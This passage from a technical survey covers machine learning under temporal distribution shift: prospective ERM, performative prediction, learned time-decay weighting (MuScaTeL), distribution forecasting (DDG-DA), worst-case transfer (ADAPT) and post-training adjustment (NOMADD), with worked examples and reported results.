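De Silva and colleagues tested prospective ERM on three kinds of data. In the synthetic problem, the label was the sign of a number, and the correct answer reversed every 20 steps. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), they built four tasks from overlapping groups of classes and moved to the next task every 10 steps. The same label stood for different classes in different tasks. Guessing would give an error rate of 50% on the synthetic data and 74.2% on the images.

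They compared it with three methods that don't use time. Follow-the-Leader runs ERM on all past data, online gradient descent makes one update per step from the last eight examples, and Bayesian gradient descent is a continual learning method that needs no information about when tasks change. The sequences had 10,000 steps for the synthetic data and 50,000 for the images. At various times they froze each model and scored it on the rest of the sequence, using five random seeds.

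With time as an input, the error rate fell to zero on the synthetic data and approached the best achievable value on both image datasets. The other methods did far worse, and on synthetic tasks that switched, they stayed at chance level. Freezing puts methods designed for constant updating at a disadvantage, but even when they kept updating, their errors jumped whenever the task switched.

The way the experiments represented time also favoured prospective ERM. The model received the time as 25 pairs of sine and cosine waves, with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. A full cycle of tasks always lasted 40 steps, so one pair had exactly the right period. The results also depended on where the waves entered the network. On CIFAR-10, feeding them in alongside the image instead of near the output raised the error rate by almost 20 percentage points.

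In further experiments, the order of tasks was partly random. One random process switched between tasks 1 and 2 for ten steps, then another switched between tasks 3 and 4 for ten steps. A learner could use the time to predict the pair, but not which task within it. Prospective ERM again approached the best achievable risk, while the other methods didn't.

When two tasks alternated at random, Prospective ERM did no better than Follow-the-Leader, because the time doesn't reveal which task is current. This was unavoidable for the undiscounted average. But with a discount factor of 0.95, the same formula as before gives an achievable error rate of about 42% on the synthetic data for a learner that uses the latest task to predict the next few. A model for such data also needs recent observations as input.

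### How to represent time

Bai and colleagues showed how much a model's performance depends on how time is encoded in its input. They created a process with a steady trend, in which two clusters of inputs and the boundary between them moved along a line. A network that received powers of the time (t, t², t³ and so on) did best on this process, while one that received sine and cosine waves did best on a repeating cycle. The theorem allows for both encodings because it assumes that the learner's class contains a good sequence, but a practitioner has to supply that class.

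A flexible model can score well on a shuffled held-out set by learning separately what was true in each past month, so testing whether the pattern continues requires later records.

The follow-up relaxed some other conditions of the original experiments. Prospective ERM still worked when the number of examples per step varied at random, with none at some steps and several at others. It also worked when the network saw each example only once, but it then needed nearly ten times the roughly 250 examples required in ordinary training. Boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, learned faster than neural networks. All of these tests used artificial processes.

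### Which real drifts have a pattern

Many real datasets contain cycles. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), for example, uses yearly and daily cycles for weather data and monthly and weekly ones for insurance data. But a learner also needs to see a cycle repeat enough times. Three years of a shop's records contain more than 150 weeks but only three Decembers. Even if there are enough records to estimate what customers bought in each December, three Decembers are weak evidence about the next one.

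Other changes, such as the shift in the use of "neural network attack", happen only once, so a model can't predict them from earlier cycles. If the shift had already begun in the training data, a model could extend the trend, but it might extend it too far. If the shift had not begun, knowing the date would not help the model predict it.

De Silva and colleagues avoided the standard continual learning benchmarks because the distributions in them don't change predictably, and they left open which real applications would benefit. Other methods have also had their clearest successes on artificial drift. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) reports over 97% accuracy on a problem in which two interleaved clouds of points rotate by 18° at a time. The model was trained on the first 15 positions and tested on the next five. In *NOMADD*, Shah and Burghardt (2026) extrapolate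 changes in a model's parameters. Their gains were largest on synthetic data that moved on a fixed schedule and smaller on real data.

### When predictions change the data

In all of these examples, the data change in the same way whatever the model predicts. A spam filter, by contrast, affects its own future data, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past it. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model that is best on the initial data is unlikely to be the best after deployment. A near-future validation window doesn't solve this problem, because its data were generated while an earlier model was in use.

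De Silva and colleagues give an example in which the prediction influences the next label. If the learner predicts 0, the label stays the same with probability θ₀, and if it predicts 1, the label stays the same with probability θ₁. Suppose θ₀ = 0.9 and θ₁ = 0.1. When the current label is 0, either prediction has a 90% chance of being right, and when it is 1, either has a 10% chance. Both predictions are therefore equally accurate at the next step. In the long run, however, a rule that always predicts 0 is wrong 50% of the time, while a rule that repeats the current label is wrong only 18% of the time, because its predictions usually bring the label back to 0 and keep it there.

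Their simulation doesn't test this effect. They set both probabilities to 0.1, so the predictions didn't influence the labels, and the best achievable risk was 0.357, the same as without feedback.

In *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*, Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025) extended the convergence theorem to learners that act. Such a learner observes only the result of the action it took, so they used a second model to estimate the results of the actions it did not take. In their test, an agent moved along a track of seven cells while rewards appeared alternately in two of them and then faded. After 200 steps of mostly random movement, the agent needed about 20 more to learn the best policy. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms took orders of magnitude longer when given the time as an input, and never found the best policy without it. The agent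 had to plan ahead because its position determined which rewards it collected, but it could not alter the rewards' fixed timetable, so the test did not include drift caused by the learner.

In most applications, drift comes partly from the model and partly from elsewhere. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent this as a mixture,

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

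where P_t is the part of the data that changes independently of the model and α_t is its share. They study repeated retraining, in which each new model minimises the loss on data that arose under the previous one. The target is a stable model, which is optimal for the data that result from its own deployment. (Another model might have a lower loss on the data that result from deploying it.) Each retraining multiplies the distance from the current stable model by at most

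(1 − α_t) εβ/μ.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β how strongly the gradient of the loss responds to the data, and μ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If εβ/μ is 1.2 and all of the data respond to the model, retraining is not guaranteed to converge. If half of the data are independent of the model, the factor is 0.6, and each retraining removes at least 40% of the distance to the stable model. But the stable model moves when P_t changes, and retraining can't keep up if that movement is fast and unpredictable.

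Lee and Zrnic simulated both situations with credit data, assuming that applicants would change some of their characteristics to get better scores. A larger independent share reduced the excess loss when P_t was constant and increased it when P_t jumped at random. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes a similar stabilising effect in generative models, which can degenerate when trained repeatedly on generated text but may remain stable if the training data also include fresh real data.

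Past records can't show how people would have reacted to a model that nobody deployed. One of Lee and Zrnic's algorithms searches for the model with the lowest loss after deployment by running two slightly different models at the same time and comparing their losses. Lee and Zrnic suggest running each model on half of the population. A company choosing between classifiers A and B could run the same kind of trial if one group's reactions don't affect the other group's data.

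## Learning training weights from a near-future validation window

A learner with several years of labelled data can also keep all of it and decide how much each example should count. To maximise forward transfer, Jain and Shenoy learn these weights from the data. Their method, MuScaTeL, trains a classifier on weighted past data and adjusts the weights so that the classifier does well on data from just after the training period. (The first version of their paper, *Learning on non-stationary data with re-weighting* (2022), calls the method LATER.)

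### Exponential decay

Weighted training minimises

(1/N) × Σ wᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where wᵢ is the weight of training example i. The simplest weights that favour recent data decay exponentially:

wᵢ = e^(−z tᵢ).

Here tᵢ is the example's age and z is the decay rate. The weight halves every (ln 2)/z years. With a half-life of one year, a three-year-old example counts an eighth as much as a new one. If examples have arrived at a steady rate for a long time, those from the last year have half of the total weight.

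*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) compares exponential decay with a sliding window. Under steady drift, an exponentially weighted average lags behind the current value by a constant amount. After a sudden change, a window drops all outdated data once its full length has passed, whereas under exponential decay the share of outdated data halves with every half-life and never reaches zero. With a half-life of one year, the weighted data are 1.44 years old on average, the same as in a window of 2.9 years, so the two methods lag equally under steady drift. One year after a sudden change, outdated data would have 50% of the weight under exponential decay and 65% in the window. After three years, they would still have 12.5% under exponential decay, but the window would contain none.

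Month-by-month updating also reduces the influence of old data, because later updates partly overwrite earlier ones. In *Learning the importance of training data under concept drift*, Jain and Shenoy (2024) compared a photo classifier updated monthly with one trained on all months in random order. The updated classifier was much less accurate at the end of training, but it lost accuracy more slowly on later photos. Jain and Shenoy wanted to keep the higher accuracy of training on all months together while controlling how much old data influence the classifier.

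*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* derives the best weights for random drift. If each period has so few examples that sampling noise outweighs the drift, equal weights are best. If drift dominates and successive periods have a correlation of φ, the best weights put a share φ on the latest period and spread the rest equally over all periods. If each period also has temporary disturbances, it is better to spread the latest period's share over past periods with exponentially decaying weights, which averages out the disturbances. In each of these cases some of the weight doesn't decay at all, so even simple random drift can call for a mixture of decay rates.

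### Mixtures of decay rates

MuScaTeL uses a mixture of this kind:

w = z₁e^(−a₁t) + z₂e^(−a₂t) + … + z_K e^(−a_K t).

Jain and Shenoy fix the constants a₁, …, a_K in advance, each four times the one before, and learn only the mixing weights z. With eight constants, the longest half-life is 16,384 times the shortest, roughly the ratio of two years to one hour. (The paper gives K as 16 in the main text and 8 in the appendix. Using 16 instead of 8 made no noticeable difference, and neither did doubling or halving all the constants.)

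Pictures of shopfronts may go out of date within a few years, while pictures of mountains stay useful for decades. A single set of mixing weights would treat all examples of the same age alike, so MuScaTeL has a second, much smaller network, the scorer, which takes an image and outputs its mixing weights. The scorer doesn't receive the image's age, which enters only through the exponentials.

Suppose there are two decay rates, with half-lives of one and ten years. The scorer gives a shopfront the mixing weights (0.9, 0.1) and a mountain (0.1, 0.9):

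| Age | One-year half-life alone | Ten-year half-life alone | Shopfront (0.9, 0.1) | Mountain (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 5 years | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 10 years | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

At five years, the shopfront's importance is 0.9 × 0.031 + 0.1 × 0.707 ≈ 0.10, and the mountain's is 0.1 × 0.031 + 0.9 × 0.707 ≈ 0.64. The two pictures counted equally when new, but the mountain now counts more than six times as much. The shopfront's weight nearly halves in the first year but takes five years to halve from age five, a pattern no single exponential can produce.

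Bennett and Clarkson (2022), in *Time Series Prediction under Distribution Shift using Differentiable Forgetting*, had already learned decay curves from recent validation data, with the same curve for every example. They compared a single decay rate with a curve that combines three forms of decay. In one simulation, the relation between successive values moved steadily from strongly positive to strongly negative. The squared error, in thousandths, was 17.2 with equal weights, 3.10 with a recent window, 3.00 with the best single rate from a grid search, and 2.80 with the combined curve. Without drift, equal weights were slightly better than the combined curve (2.54 against 2.57). The gains on real data were small. In a model of daily share returns, the combined curve had about 4% less error than equal weights.

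The model itself can also include several timescales. In *Learning in temporally structured environments*, Jones, Scott and colleagues (2023) split each parameter of a neural network into parts that learn and decay at different rates.

### The nested optimisation

The scorer's parameters φ affect the validation loss only through the classifier, which makes one optimisation problem part of another. The inner problem trains the classifier's parameters θ on weighted past data:

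θ*(φ) = arg min over θ of (1/N) × Σ w_φ(xᵢ, tᵢ) ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ)).

The outer problem looks for the scorer whose classifier has the lowest loss on the M examples in the near-future validation window:

φ* = arg min over φ of (1/M) × Σ ℓ(yⱼ, f_θ*(φ)(xⱼ)).

The validation examples all count equally, and the classifier never trains on them directly.

Suppose a model predicts a single number θ. Its old training examples average 0 and have weight w, while equally many recent examples average 10 and have weight 1. Up to a constant, the weighted loss is ½[wθ² + (θ − 10)²], which is smallest at θ* = 10/(1 + w). With equal weights, the model predicts 5. If the validation examples average 9, the best weight is w = 1/9, which moves the prediction to 9. If the values keep rising and the validation examples average 12, the best weight is w = 0, which ignores the old data but only moves the prediction to 10.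 Weights can change the mixture of past data but cannot extend a trend beyond it, whereas a predictor that takes time as an input might.

### Calculating the gradient

Improving the scorer by gradient descent requires knowing how the trained classifier would change if the weights changed. Retraining the classifier for every small change would take far too long. However, the gradient of the training loss L with respect to θ is zero at the optimum, and it stays zero when φ changes and θ* moves with it. Differentiating this condition with respect to φ gives

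H × dθ*/dφ + ∂²L/∂θ∂φ = 0, so dθ*/dφ = −H⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂θ∂φ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to θ. Multiplying dθ*/dφ by the gradient of the validation loss with respect to θ gives the implicit gradient, which the optimiser uses to update the scorer.

In the one-number example, w takes the place of φ. At w = 1, H is 1 + w = 2 and the mixed derivative is θ* = 5, so raising w lowers the prediction at a rate of 5/2 = 2.5. The validation examples average 9, so the gradient of the validation loss ½(θ − 9)² is 5 − 9 = −4. The implicit gradient is (−4) × (−2.5) = 10, which means a larger w would increase the validation loss, so gradient descent lowers w.

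For a neural network, H is far too large to invert. Jain and Shenoy use ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, and its Hessian would have more than 600 trillion entries. They follow Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2020) and replace the inverse with a sum,

H⁻¹ ≈ β × Σ (I − βH)^j, for j = 0, 1, 2, …,

where β is the classifier's learning rate. If H = 2 and β = 0.25, the terms are 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on, which add up towards the correct value of 0.5. A computer can work out each term's contribution without storing H. The result is approximate, because the sum stops after a limited number of terms and the classifier isn't exactly at its optimum. In their experiments, the classifier made five updates for every update of the scorer.

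An alternating update takes less computation and looks only one training step ahead. In the general procedure described in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025), the learner tentatively updates the model with the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the tentative model's validation loss, and then updates the real model with the new weights. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) explains that an example's weight rises if its gradient agrees with the average validation gradient and falls if the two oppose each other. When the one-number model predicts 5, the gradient is 5 on the old examples, −5 on the recent ones and −4 on the validation examples, so the recent examples gain weight and the old ones lose it. MuScaTeL can't adjust each weight separately, because a change in the scorer also affects the weights of similar images.

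Jain and Shenoy put the running time per epoch, or pass through the data, at 1.2 to 1.5 times that of ordinary training.

### How the search can go wrong

*A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (2023) shows that learning the weights and the model at the same time can leave only a few training examples with any weight, so that the model generalises badly. Updating the model much faster than the weights avoids the problem but takes a long time. MuScaTeL's shared scorer probably makes it less likely that a few examples will take all the weight, and the average weights that Jain and Shenoy plot remain substantial even for old photos.

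Gradient descent can also settle on poor weights. In Bennett and Clarkson's simulation of steady drift, gradient descent found a single decay rate that performed no better than equal weights, although a grid search with the same validation data found a much better rate.

Overfitting to the validation window is another risk. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, derive error bounds that depend on the complexity of both the weight class and the model class, so a more flexible scorer loosens the bounds. *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) measures how far validation loss falls below test loss when cross-validation chooses the data weights. The gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√m as the number of validation examples m grew from 10 to 1,000. At that rate, it would be about 45 times smaller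 with two million examples than with 1,000.

Even two million photos from one half-year reflect the fashions and events of those months, and adding more photos from the same months would not change this. Once a learner has optimised its weights against a validation window, a clean estimate of future performance requires a test period after that window.

### The photo experiment

Jain and Shenoy's largest experiment has such a test period. The task is to identify which of 712 regions of the world a photo comes from, using 39 million photos from 2004 to 2014. They trained on the first 18 million photos (about 54 months), used the next 2 million (about six months) for validation, and tested on the last 19 million (about 60 months). They trained every method for 75 epochs and did not update the models during the test period.

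| Test period | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, MuScaTeL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 45.9% | 49.1% | 3.2 points |
| Year 5 | 41.0% | 47.2% | 6.2 points |

The table caption in their paper labels these figures as error rates, but they are accuracies. ERM's accuracy fell 4.9 points between the first and fifth years, while MuScaTeL's fell 1.9. The fifth-year gain is the 15% relative improvement that Jain and Shenoy cite in their 2024 summary.

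In the paper's 2022 version, MuScaTeL's unweighted accuracy on the training period began to fall after about 40 epochs, while its accuracy on the validation and test periods was still rising at 75 epochs. The other methods levelled off earlier. One would expect this kind of trade-off from weights that favour future performance over the distant past.

Jain and Shenoy also tested the parts of the method separately. On the photo data, the order from lowest to highest future accuracy was:

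1. a single decay rate for all photos;
2. RHO-loss, a rival method that uses validation data to select training examples for each batch;
3. a mixture of decay rates, the same for all photos;
4. a mixture that the scorer chooses for each photo.

In a second comparison, a scorer that ignored age did better than ordinary training. Adding one decay rate improved the result, and adding several improved it further. A linear decline in weight did somewhat worse than an exponential one.

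The shared mixture may have been tuned less thoroughly than the scorer, which would make the comparison between a shared mixture and a separate one for each photo less fair. The 2022 version proposes grid search for the shared mixture, but trying only five values for each of eight mixing weights would take 390,625 training runs.

The learned weights help explain the results. The single decay rate was steep. The scorer's mixtures declined more gradually on average, but photos of the same age had very different weights. Even the scorer without access to age gave older photos somewhat less weight, so the images must contain clues to their age, such as picture quality. In CLEAR, a collection of photos of everyday objects spanning ten years, photos of modern-looking cameras and computers received the highest weights. Heat maps showed that the scorer relied mainly on the objects rather than their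 backgrounds.

MuScaTeL also works in continual learning, where a model sees the photos in batches of a million, about three months' worth, and can't return to earlier batches. Jain and Shenoy used the most recent tenth of each batch to tune the weights, and tested the model on the next batch. MuScaTeL did better than the continual learning methods they compared it with. But a MuScaTeL model trained on five years of photos at once, then left unchanged, was about six points more accurate at the start of the test period than versions that learned batch by batch. It stayed ahead for around three and a half years, even though the other versions kept learning from new photos. They probably fell behind partly because they trained too little on each batch, since additional passes helped up to a point.

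### Where the gain comes from

In the photo experiment, ERM used the validation months only to decide when to stop training. MuScaTeL's classifier didn't train on them directly either, so both had the same 18 million training photos. However, a company using ERM would have no reason to leave out the latest two million. How much this omission hurt ERM can only be estimated. ERM lost about 1.2 points a year during the test period, so moving its whole training period forward by six months might add 0.6 points, and 11% more photos might add a little more. This estimate is well below MuScaTeL's lead of 3.2 to 6.2 points.

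Most of the rival methods also beat ERM on later photos. One of them, Meta-Weight-Net, uses a small network to weight each example based on the classifier's current loss on it, ignoring the example's age. *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift* (2026) states Meta-Weight-Net's main assumption, that the validation examples follow the same distribution as the data the model will be used on. A window just after the training data satisfies this assumption better than a shuffled sample does. Jain and Shenoy therefore attribute the rivals' gains to the choice of validation period.

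Weighting can also help for reasons unrelated to time. *DataRater* (2025) learns weights by a similar nested method, and its weights reflected how noisy each training sequence was. Many holiday photos, such as close-ups of food, give little clue to their location, and a classifier may do better if they count less. In the 2022 version, MuScaTeL improved accuracy on past as well as future data, which suggests that part of the gain is general. To separate the two effects, one could train the same scorer against two million photos drawn at random from the whole training period. If it did equally well on later photos, the gain would not depend on using a near-future window.

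Jain and Shenoy also tested MuScaTeL on several smaller datasets, and their 2024 summary reports gains over the best earlier method on each. Their results on the Wild-Time benchmark don't fully support this. On yearbook portraits from after the training period, MuScaTeL scored 82.78%, while LISA, which trains on blends of selected examples, scored 83.65%. The comparison also leaves out results that Yao and colleagues had already published. A method that averages a network's parameters during training scored 84.25% on the portraits, and continual learning methods scored higher than MuScaTeL on hospital readmissions and paper titles. In this benchmark, ERM did train on the entire period before the cutoff. It scored 79.50% on the portraits, but with a standard deviation of 6.23 points across three random seeds, so MuScaTeL's three-point lead over ERM is weak evidence that it performs better.

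### Later tests of time-based weights

No direct replication of the photo experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest recent work tests RIDER, the method in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*. RIDER's weights depend only on the data's age and combine an equal weight for all periods, an extra weight for the latest period and an exponential decay. RIDER resembles MuScaTeL's shared mixture but has no scorer.

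On the yearbook portraits, the researchers took networks already trained by 11 different methods and used RIDER's weights to fit a new final layer for each. Accuracy on later portraits rose for ten of the 11 methods, in some cases only slightly. It rose from 80.93% to 84.03% for ERM, and from 81.03% to 84.89% for a continual learning method. Some of the improvement may come from refitting the final layer rather than from the weights, since the published comparison has no version refitted with equal weights. Still, weights that depended only on the age of the data raised ERM's score above MuScaTeL's 82.78%, although the two studies started from different ERM models.

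The second test predicted next-day volatility for 15 stock market indices between 2006 and 2012, with a new model every week. RIDER had lower errors than weighting the training data equally or using only the last ten weeks. Its errors were about the same as those of ordinary exponential decay (p = 0.57), and its learned weights followed a similar curve on average. A more flexible method probably had little to learn from four input variables and only four or five observations a week.

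### Five years of benefit from six months of validation

MuScaTeL's lead over ERM nearly doubled between the first and fifth test years, although it tuned its weights to only the first six months after the training data. This is possibly because the oldest training photos were about five years older than the newest validation photos, so learning which old photos still helped to classify new ones also taught the scorer which kinds of photo stay useful for several years. A classifier trained mainly on such photos should lose accuracy more slowly if the same kinds of content remain useful over the next five years. A sudden change in what people photograph could break this pattern. The experiment covers only one cutoff date, and repeating it from several would show how often the advantage lasts.

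A six-month window also rewards information that will soon be out of date. Photos of a building site may help identify a city for the next few months, so training pushes the scorer to give them a high weight, but the site may be gone by the fifth year. Six months also cover only half the yearly cycle, so the learned weights may favour one season. A company that replaces its classifier twice a year can use the short-lived information, but one that plans to keep it for five years would want weights tuned to a longer horizon.

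## Training for a predicted or a worst-case future

MuScaTeL fits its training weights to one near-future window, which has already passed by the time anyone uses the model. A learner can instead predict what the next data will look like and train for that data, or look for a model that performs tolerably well in every plausible future.

Suppose that discounts raise a shop's profit in some months, with a slope of 1, and lower it in others, with a slope of −1. If the discounts, measured from their average, have a variance of 1, a model's excess squared error is the squared difference between its slope and the true one:

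| Slope in the model | Error if the true slope is 1 | Error if the true slope is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (predicts a good month) | 0 | 4 |
| 0 (guards against both) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (a compromise) | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Relying on the prediction has a lower average error than guarding against both outcomes only if the prediction is right more than 75% of the time. At exactly 75%, these two strategies each have an average error of 1, and the compromise has an average error of 0.75.

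### Predicting the next distribution

*DDG-DA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) predicts the next data distribution and resamples old data to imitate it. In the paper's main example, an investor trains a new stock-forecasting model every month on the previous two years of data and uses it for the next month. DDG-DA adds a generator that takes a summary of this data and assigns each old example a resampling probability. The forecasting model then trains on the resampled data.

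The generator learns from a series of exercises built from past data. The first uses data from 2009 and 2010 for training and January 2011 for testing. Each later exercise moves both periods forward by a month, until the end of 2015. Li and colleagues train the generator to make the resampled data resemble the test month in each exercise, then evaluate it on data from 2016 to 2020. Unlike MuScaTeL, the generator can therefore learn how the useful examples change from month to month.

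To measure the resemblance, Li and colleagues start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They assume that the inputs have nearly the same distribution in both datasets and that labels vary around their predicted values in a bell curve of constant width. The loss then becomes

½ × Σ (ŷ(x) − y)², summed over the test month,

where ŷ is the prediction of a model trained on the resampled data. The model stands in for the distribution that it learned from. The better it predicts the test month, the closer the two distributions are taken to be.

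For this purpose they use a linear model, whose best coefficients have an exact formula:

φ = (XᵀQX)⁻¹XᵀQy.

X contains the past inputs, y the past labels and Q the resampling probabilities. If half of the shop's records have a slope of 1 and half a slope of −1, giving the first half 80% of the weight produces a slope of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The formula gives φ as an exact function of Q, so the generator can learn by ordinary gradient descent, without the approximate inverse Hessian that MuScaTeL needs. The final forecasting model can be of any kind. Replacing the linear stand-in with a small neural network gave slightly worse results.

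The main experiments compared DDG-DA with other ways of adapting to drift. For stocks, the score is the information coefficient (IC), the correlation between predicted and actual price changes, so higher is better. The other two columns give errors:

| Method | Stocks (IC) | Electricity load | Solar irradiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.1178 | 0.1877 | 21.77 |
| Exponential decay | 0.1234 | 0.1839 | 21.68 |
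| Adaptive random forest | 0.1240 | 0.1733 | 21.10 |
| DDG-DA | 0.1312 | 0.1622 | 18.80 |

Electricity use and sunlight follow daily and yearly cycles, so past shifts should help predict future ones. The advantage on stocks is more surprising, and later tests only partly support it. The original stock data were private, so the developers of Qlib, Microsoft's open-source investment software, repeated the experiment on public data. In their published results, DDG-DA raised the IC of a linear model from 0.0945 to 0.0983 but lowered its annualised return from 8.6% to 7.6%. It improved both measures for LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, raising the return from 7.7% to 12.6%.

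*DoubleAdapt* (Zhao, Kong and Shen, 2023) tested DDG-DA with four kinds of neural network on two sets of Chinese stocks. In all eight combinations, DDG-DA had a lower IC than retraining on all past data with equal weights, though by no more than 0.003. Its returns were higher in six of the eight.

Zhao and colleagues' method updates the model on the latest month only. It first transforms that month's features and labels to resemble future data, using a transformation learned from errors on later months. On the 300 largest stocks, one type of network had an IC of 0.0687 with this method, compared with 0.0629 for equal-weight retraining and 0.0623 for DDG-DA. They also separated gradual from abrupt shifts by how much an ordinary update on the latest month helped or hurt in the next month. Compared with ordinary updates, their method raised the IC from 0.0643 to 0.0755 in the quarter of periods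 with the most gradual shifts, but only from 0.0690 to 0.0699 in the quarter with the most abrupt shifts.

Other successors also moved away from resampling. *CODA* (2023) forecasts how the correlations between features will change and generates synthetic training data to match. *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024) estimates the drift since the latest labelled data and adjusts the model's parameters before each forecast.

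### Guarding against a range of futures

Hospitals often can't label enough new data to retrain their models frequently. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, therefore propose ADAPT, which trains a model for a range of possible future populations. It has three steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each past year, and another to half of the current year's data. The models are logistic regressions, so each one is a list of coefficients.
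2. Form weighted averages of these coefficients. Keep those whose loss on the other half of the current data is at most τ, which lies halfway between the loss of the current-year model and the loss of the best mixture of past models.
3. Treat each remaining mixture b as a possible future, and find the coefficients β that minimise the largest value of loss(β; b) − loss(β₀; b).

Here loss(β; b) is the expected loss of β if b correctly describes future patients, and β₀ is the current-year model. Because ADAPT subtracts the loss of β₀, it maximizes the guaranteed improvement over the current-year model, which can give a different solution from minimizing the worst-case loss. With a quadratic approximation to the loss, the solution is the mixture nearest to β₀.

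Suppose the model has a single coefficient, which is 5 in the current-year model and between 2 and 4 in the remaining mixtures. ADAPT chooses 4. If the true future value is 4, the squared error falls from 1 to 0, and if it is 2, the error falls from 9 to 4. Choosing 3 would reduce the worst error to 1, but would not improve on the current-year model if the true value were 4.

These formulas also imply that ADAPT returns the current-year model, β₀, unchanged if it does at least as well on the held-out patients as the best mixture of past models. Its loss is then no higher than τ, so β₀ is one of the remaining mixtures, and no other is nearer to β₀. ADAPT therefore changes the current-year model only when past models predict current patients better, which is most likely when current data are scarce.

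Xiong and colleagues first tested ADAPT on 15 simulated periods with 100 predictors and a sudden change in period 8. Each past period had 2,000 examples, and the current one had between 200 and 2,000. They scored each method by its lowest AUC in any later period. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. ADAPT had the highest worst-case AUC at every sample size. The simulation suited ADAPT because each period's coefficients were mostly mixtures of earlier ones. Pooling all past data was competitive only when both the training and test periods came before the sudden change.

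The clinical test used records of about 413,000 mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The models predicted suicide attempts within a year of a randomly chosen visit. The second column below averages the scores in 2020 of models trained up to various earlier years:

| Method | AUC in the training year | AUC in 2020, earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 |
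| Pooled data | 0.800 | 0.846 |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 |

Pooling never scored higher than ADAPT in the reported averages, and ADAPT's lowest score in 2020, 0.862, was above the average for pooling. The difference grew as the models aged. A pooled model trained through 2019 scored 0.888 in 2020, but one trained through 2015 scored 0.824, compared with 0.863 for ADAPT. When Xiong and colleagues applied the Boston models to patients at Duke University's hospitals in 2020, ADAPT averaged 0.800 and pooling 0.771.

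Maximin also guards against the worst mixture of past models, but it doesn't require the mixtures to fit current patients. After eight years it had lost 5.2% of its AUC above chance, less than ADAPT's 7.7% or pooling's 12.1%. It started so low, however, that it was still the worst choice, so guarding against too many futures can lower AUC more than drift does.

The clinical test limits what a hospital can conclude in two ways. The outcome takes up to a year to observe, so no hospital could have trained on all of its 2019 visits by the start of 2020. The AUC also measures how well a model ranks patients but not whether its predicted risks are correct. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* cites earlier work in which predicted risks became seriously wrong during use and a simple recalibration helped. It also cites evidence that models of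 suicide attempts can remain accurate despite large changes in medical coding. If they do, there is less decay to guard against.

A range of futures can include distributions that are not mixtures of past ones. In *Don't Look Back in Anger*, Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025) consider every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the weighted past data. This distance measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. The range can include outcomes that have never occurred, in any direction from the past data. The user has to choose its size, and a larger range leads to more cautious decisions. They found that weights that declined linearly to zero usually worked better than a fixed window or exponential decay.

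### Adjusting a model after training

NOMADD leaves the training method unchanged and adjusts the finished model, which is useful when labels arrive late, as they do for card fraud. Shah and Burghardt fit an anchor model to all past periods together and another model to each period separately. They record how far each period's parameters lie from the anchor's and compress these differences into a few common directions of change. For each direction, they fit a straight line over time and extend it h periods beyond the data:

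forecast = ℓ + s/(1 + λ) × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ).

Here ℓ is the line's level in the last period and s is its slope. The setting λ reduces the slope, and φ, which is at most 1, makes each further step smaller. NOMADD then adds a fraction α of the forecast to the anchor.

Suppose a coefficient was 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 in three successive periods, and 1.0 in the anchor. The line through the three values rises by 0.2 per period and ends 0.2 above the anchor. With φ = 0.7 and λ = 0, the forecast deviation from the anchor two periods ahead is 0.2 + 0.2 × (0.7 + 0.49) = 0.438. If α is 0.5, the adjusted coefficient is about 1.22. Simply extending the line would give 1.6.

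Shah and Burghardt choose the settings by rebuilding the whole model from earlier data for each of the last three training periods and scoring its forecast for that period. An α of 0 leaves the anchor unchanged. For XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, they keep the anchor's branches and adjust only the values at their ends. For TabPFN, a pretrained network that predicts from labelled examples in its input, they adjust the predicted log-probabilities.

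They tested the method on 15 real datasets and three synthetic ones, comparing each adjusted model with its unchanged anchor. The average changes in AUC were:

| Model | All 18 datasets | 15 real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.030 | −0.004 |
| XGBoost | +0.028 | +0.011 |
| Small neural network | +0.015 | +0.004 |
| TabPFN | +0.005 | −0.011 |
| TabPFN pretrained on drifting data | +0.007 | −0.006 |

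On real data, only XGBoost improved significantly, and the last model became significantly worse. On the synthetic problem with two rotating clouds of points, the AUC of logistic regression rose from 0.406 to 0.776.

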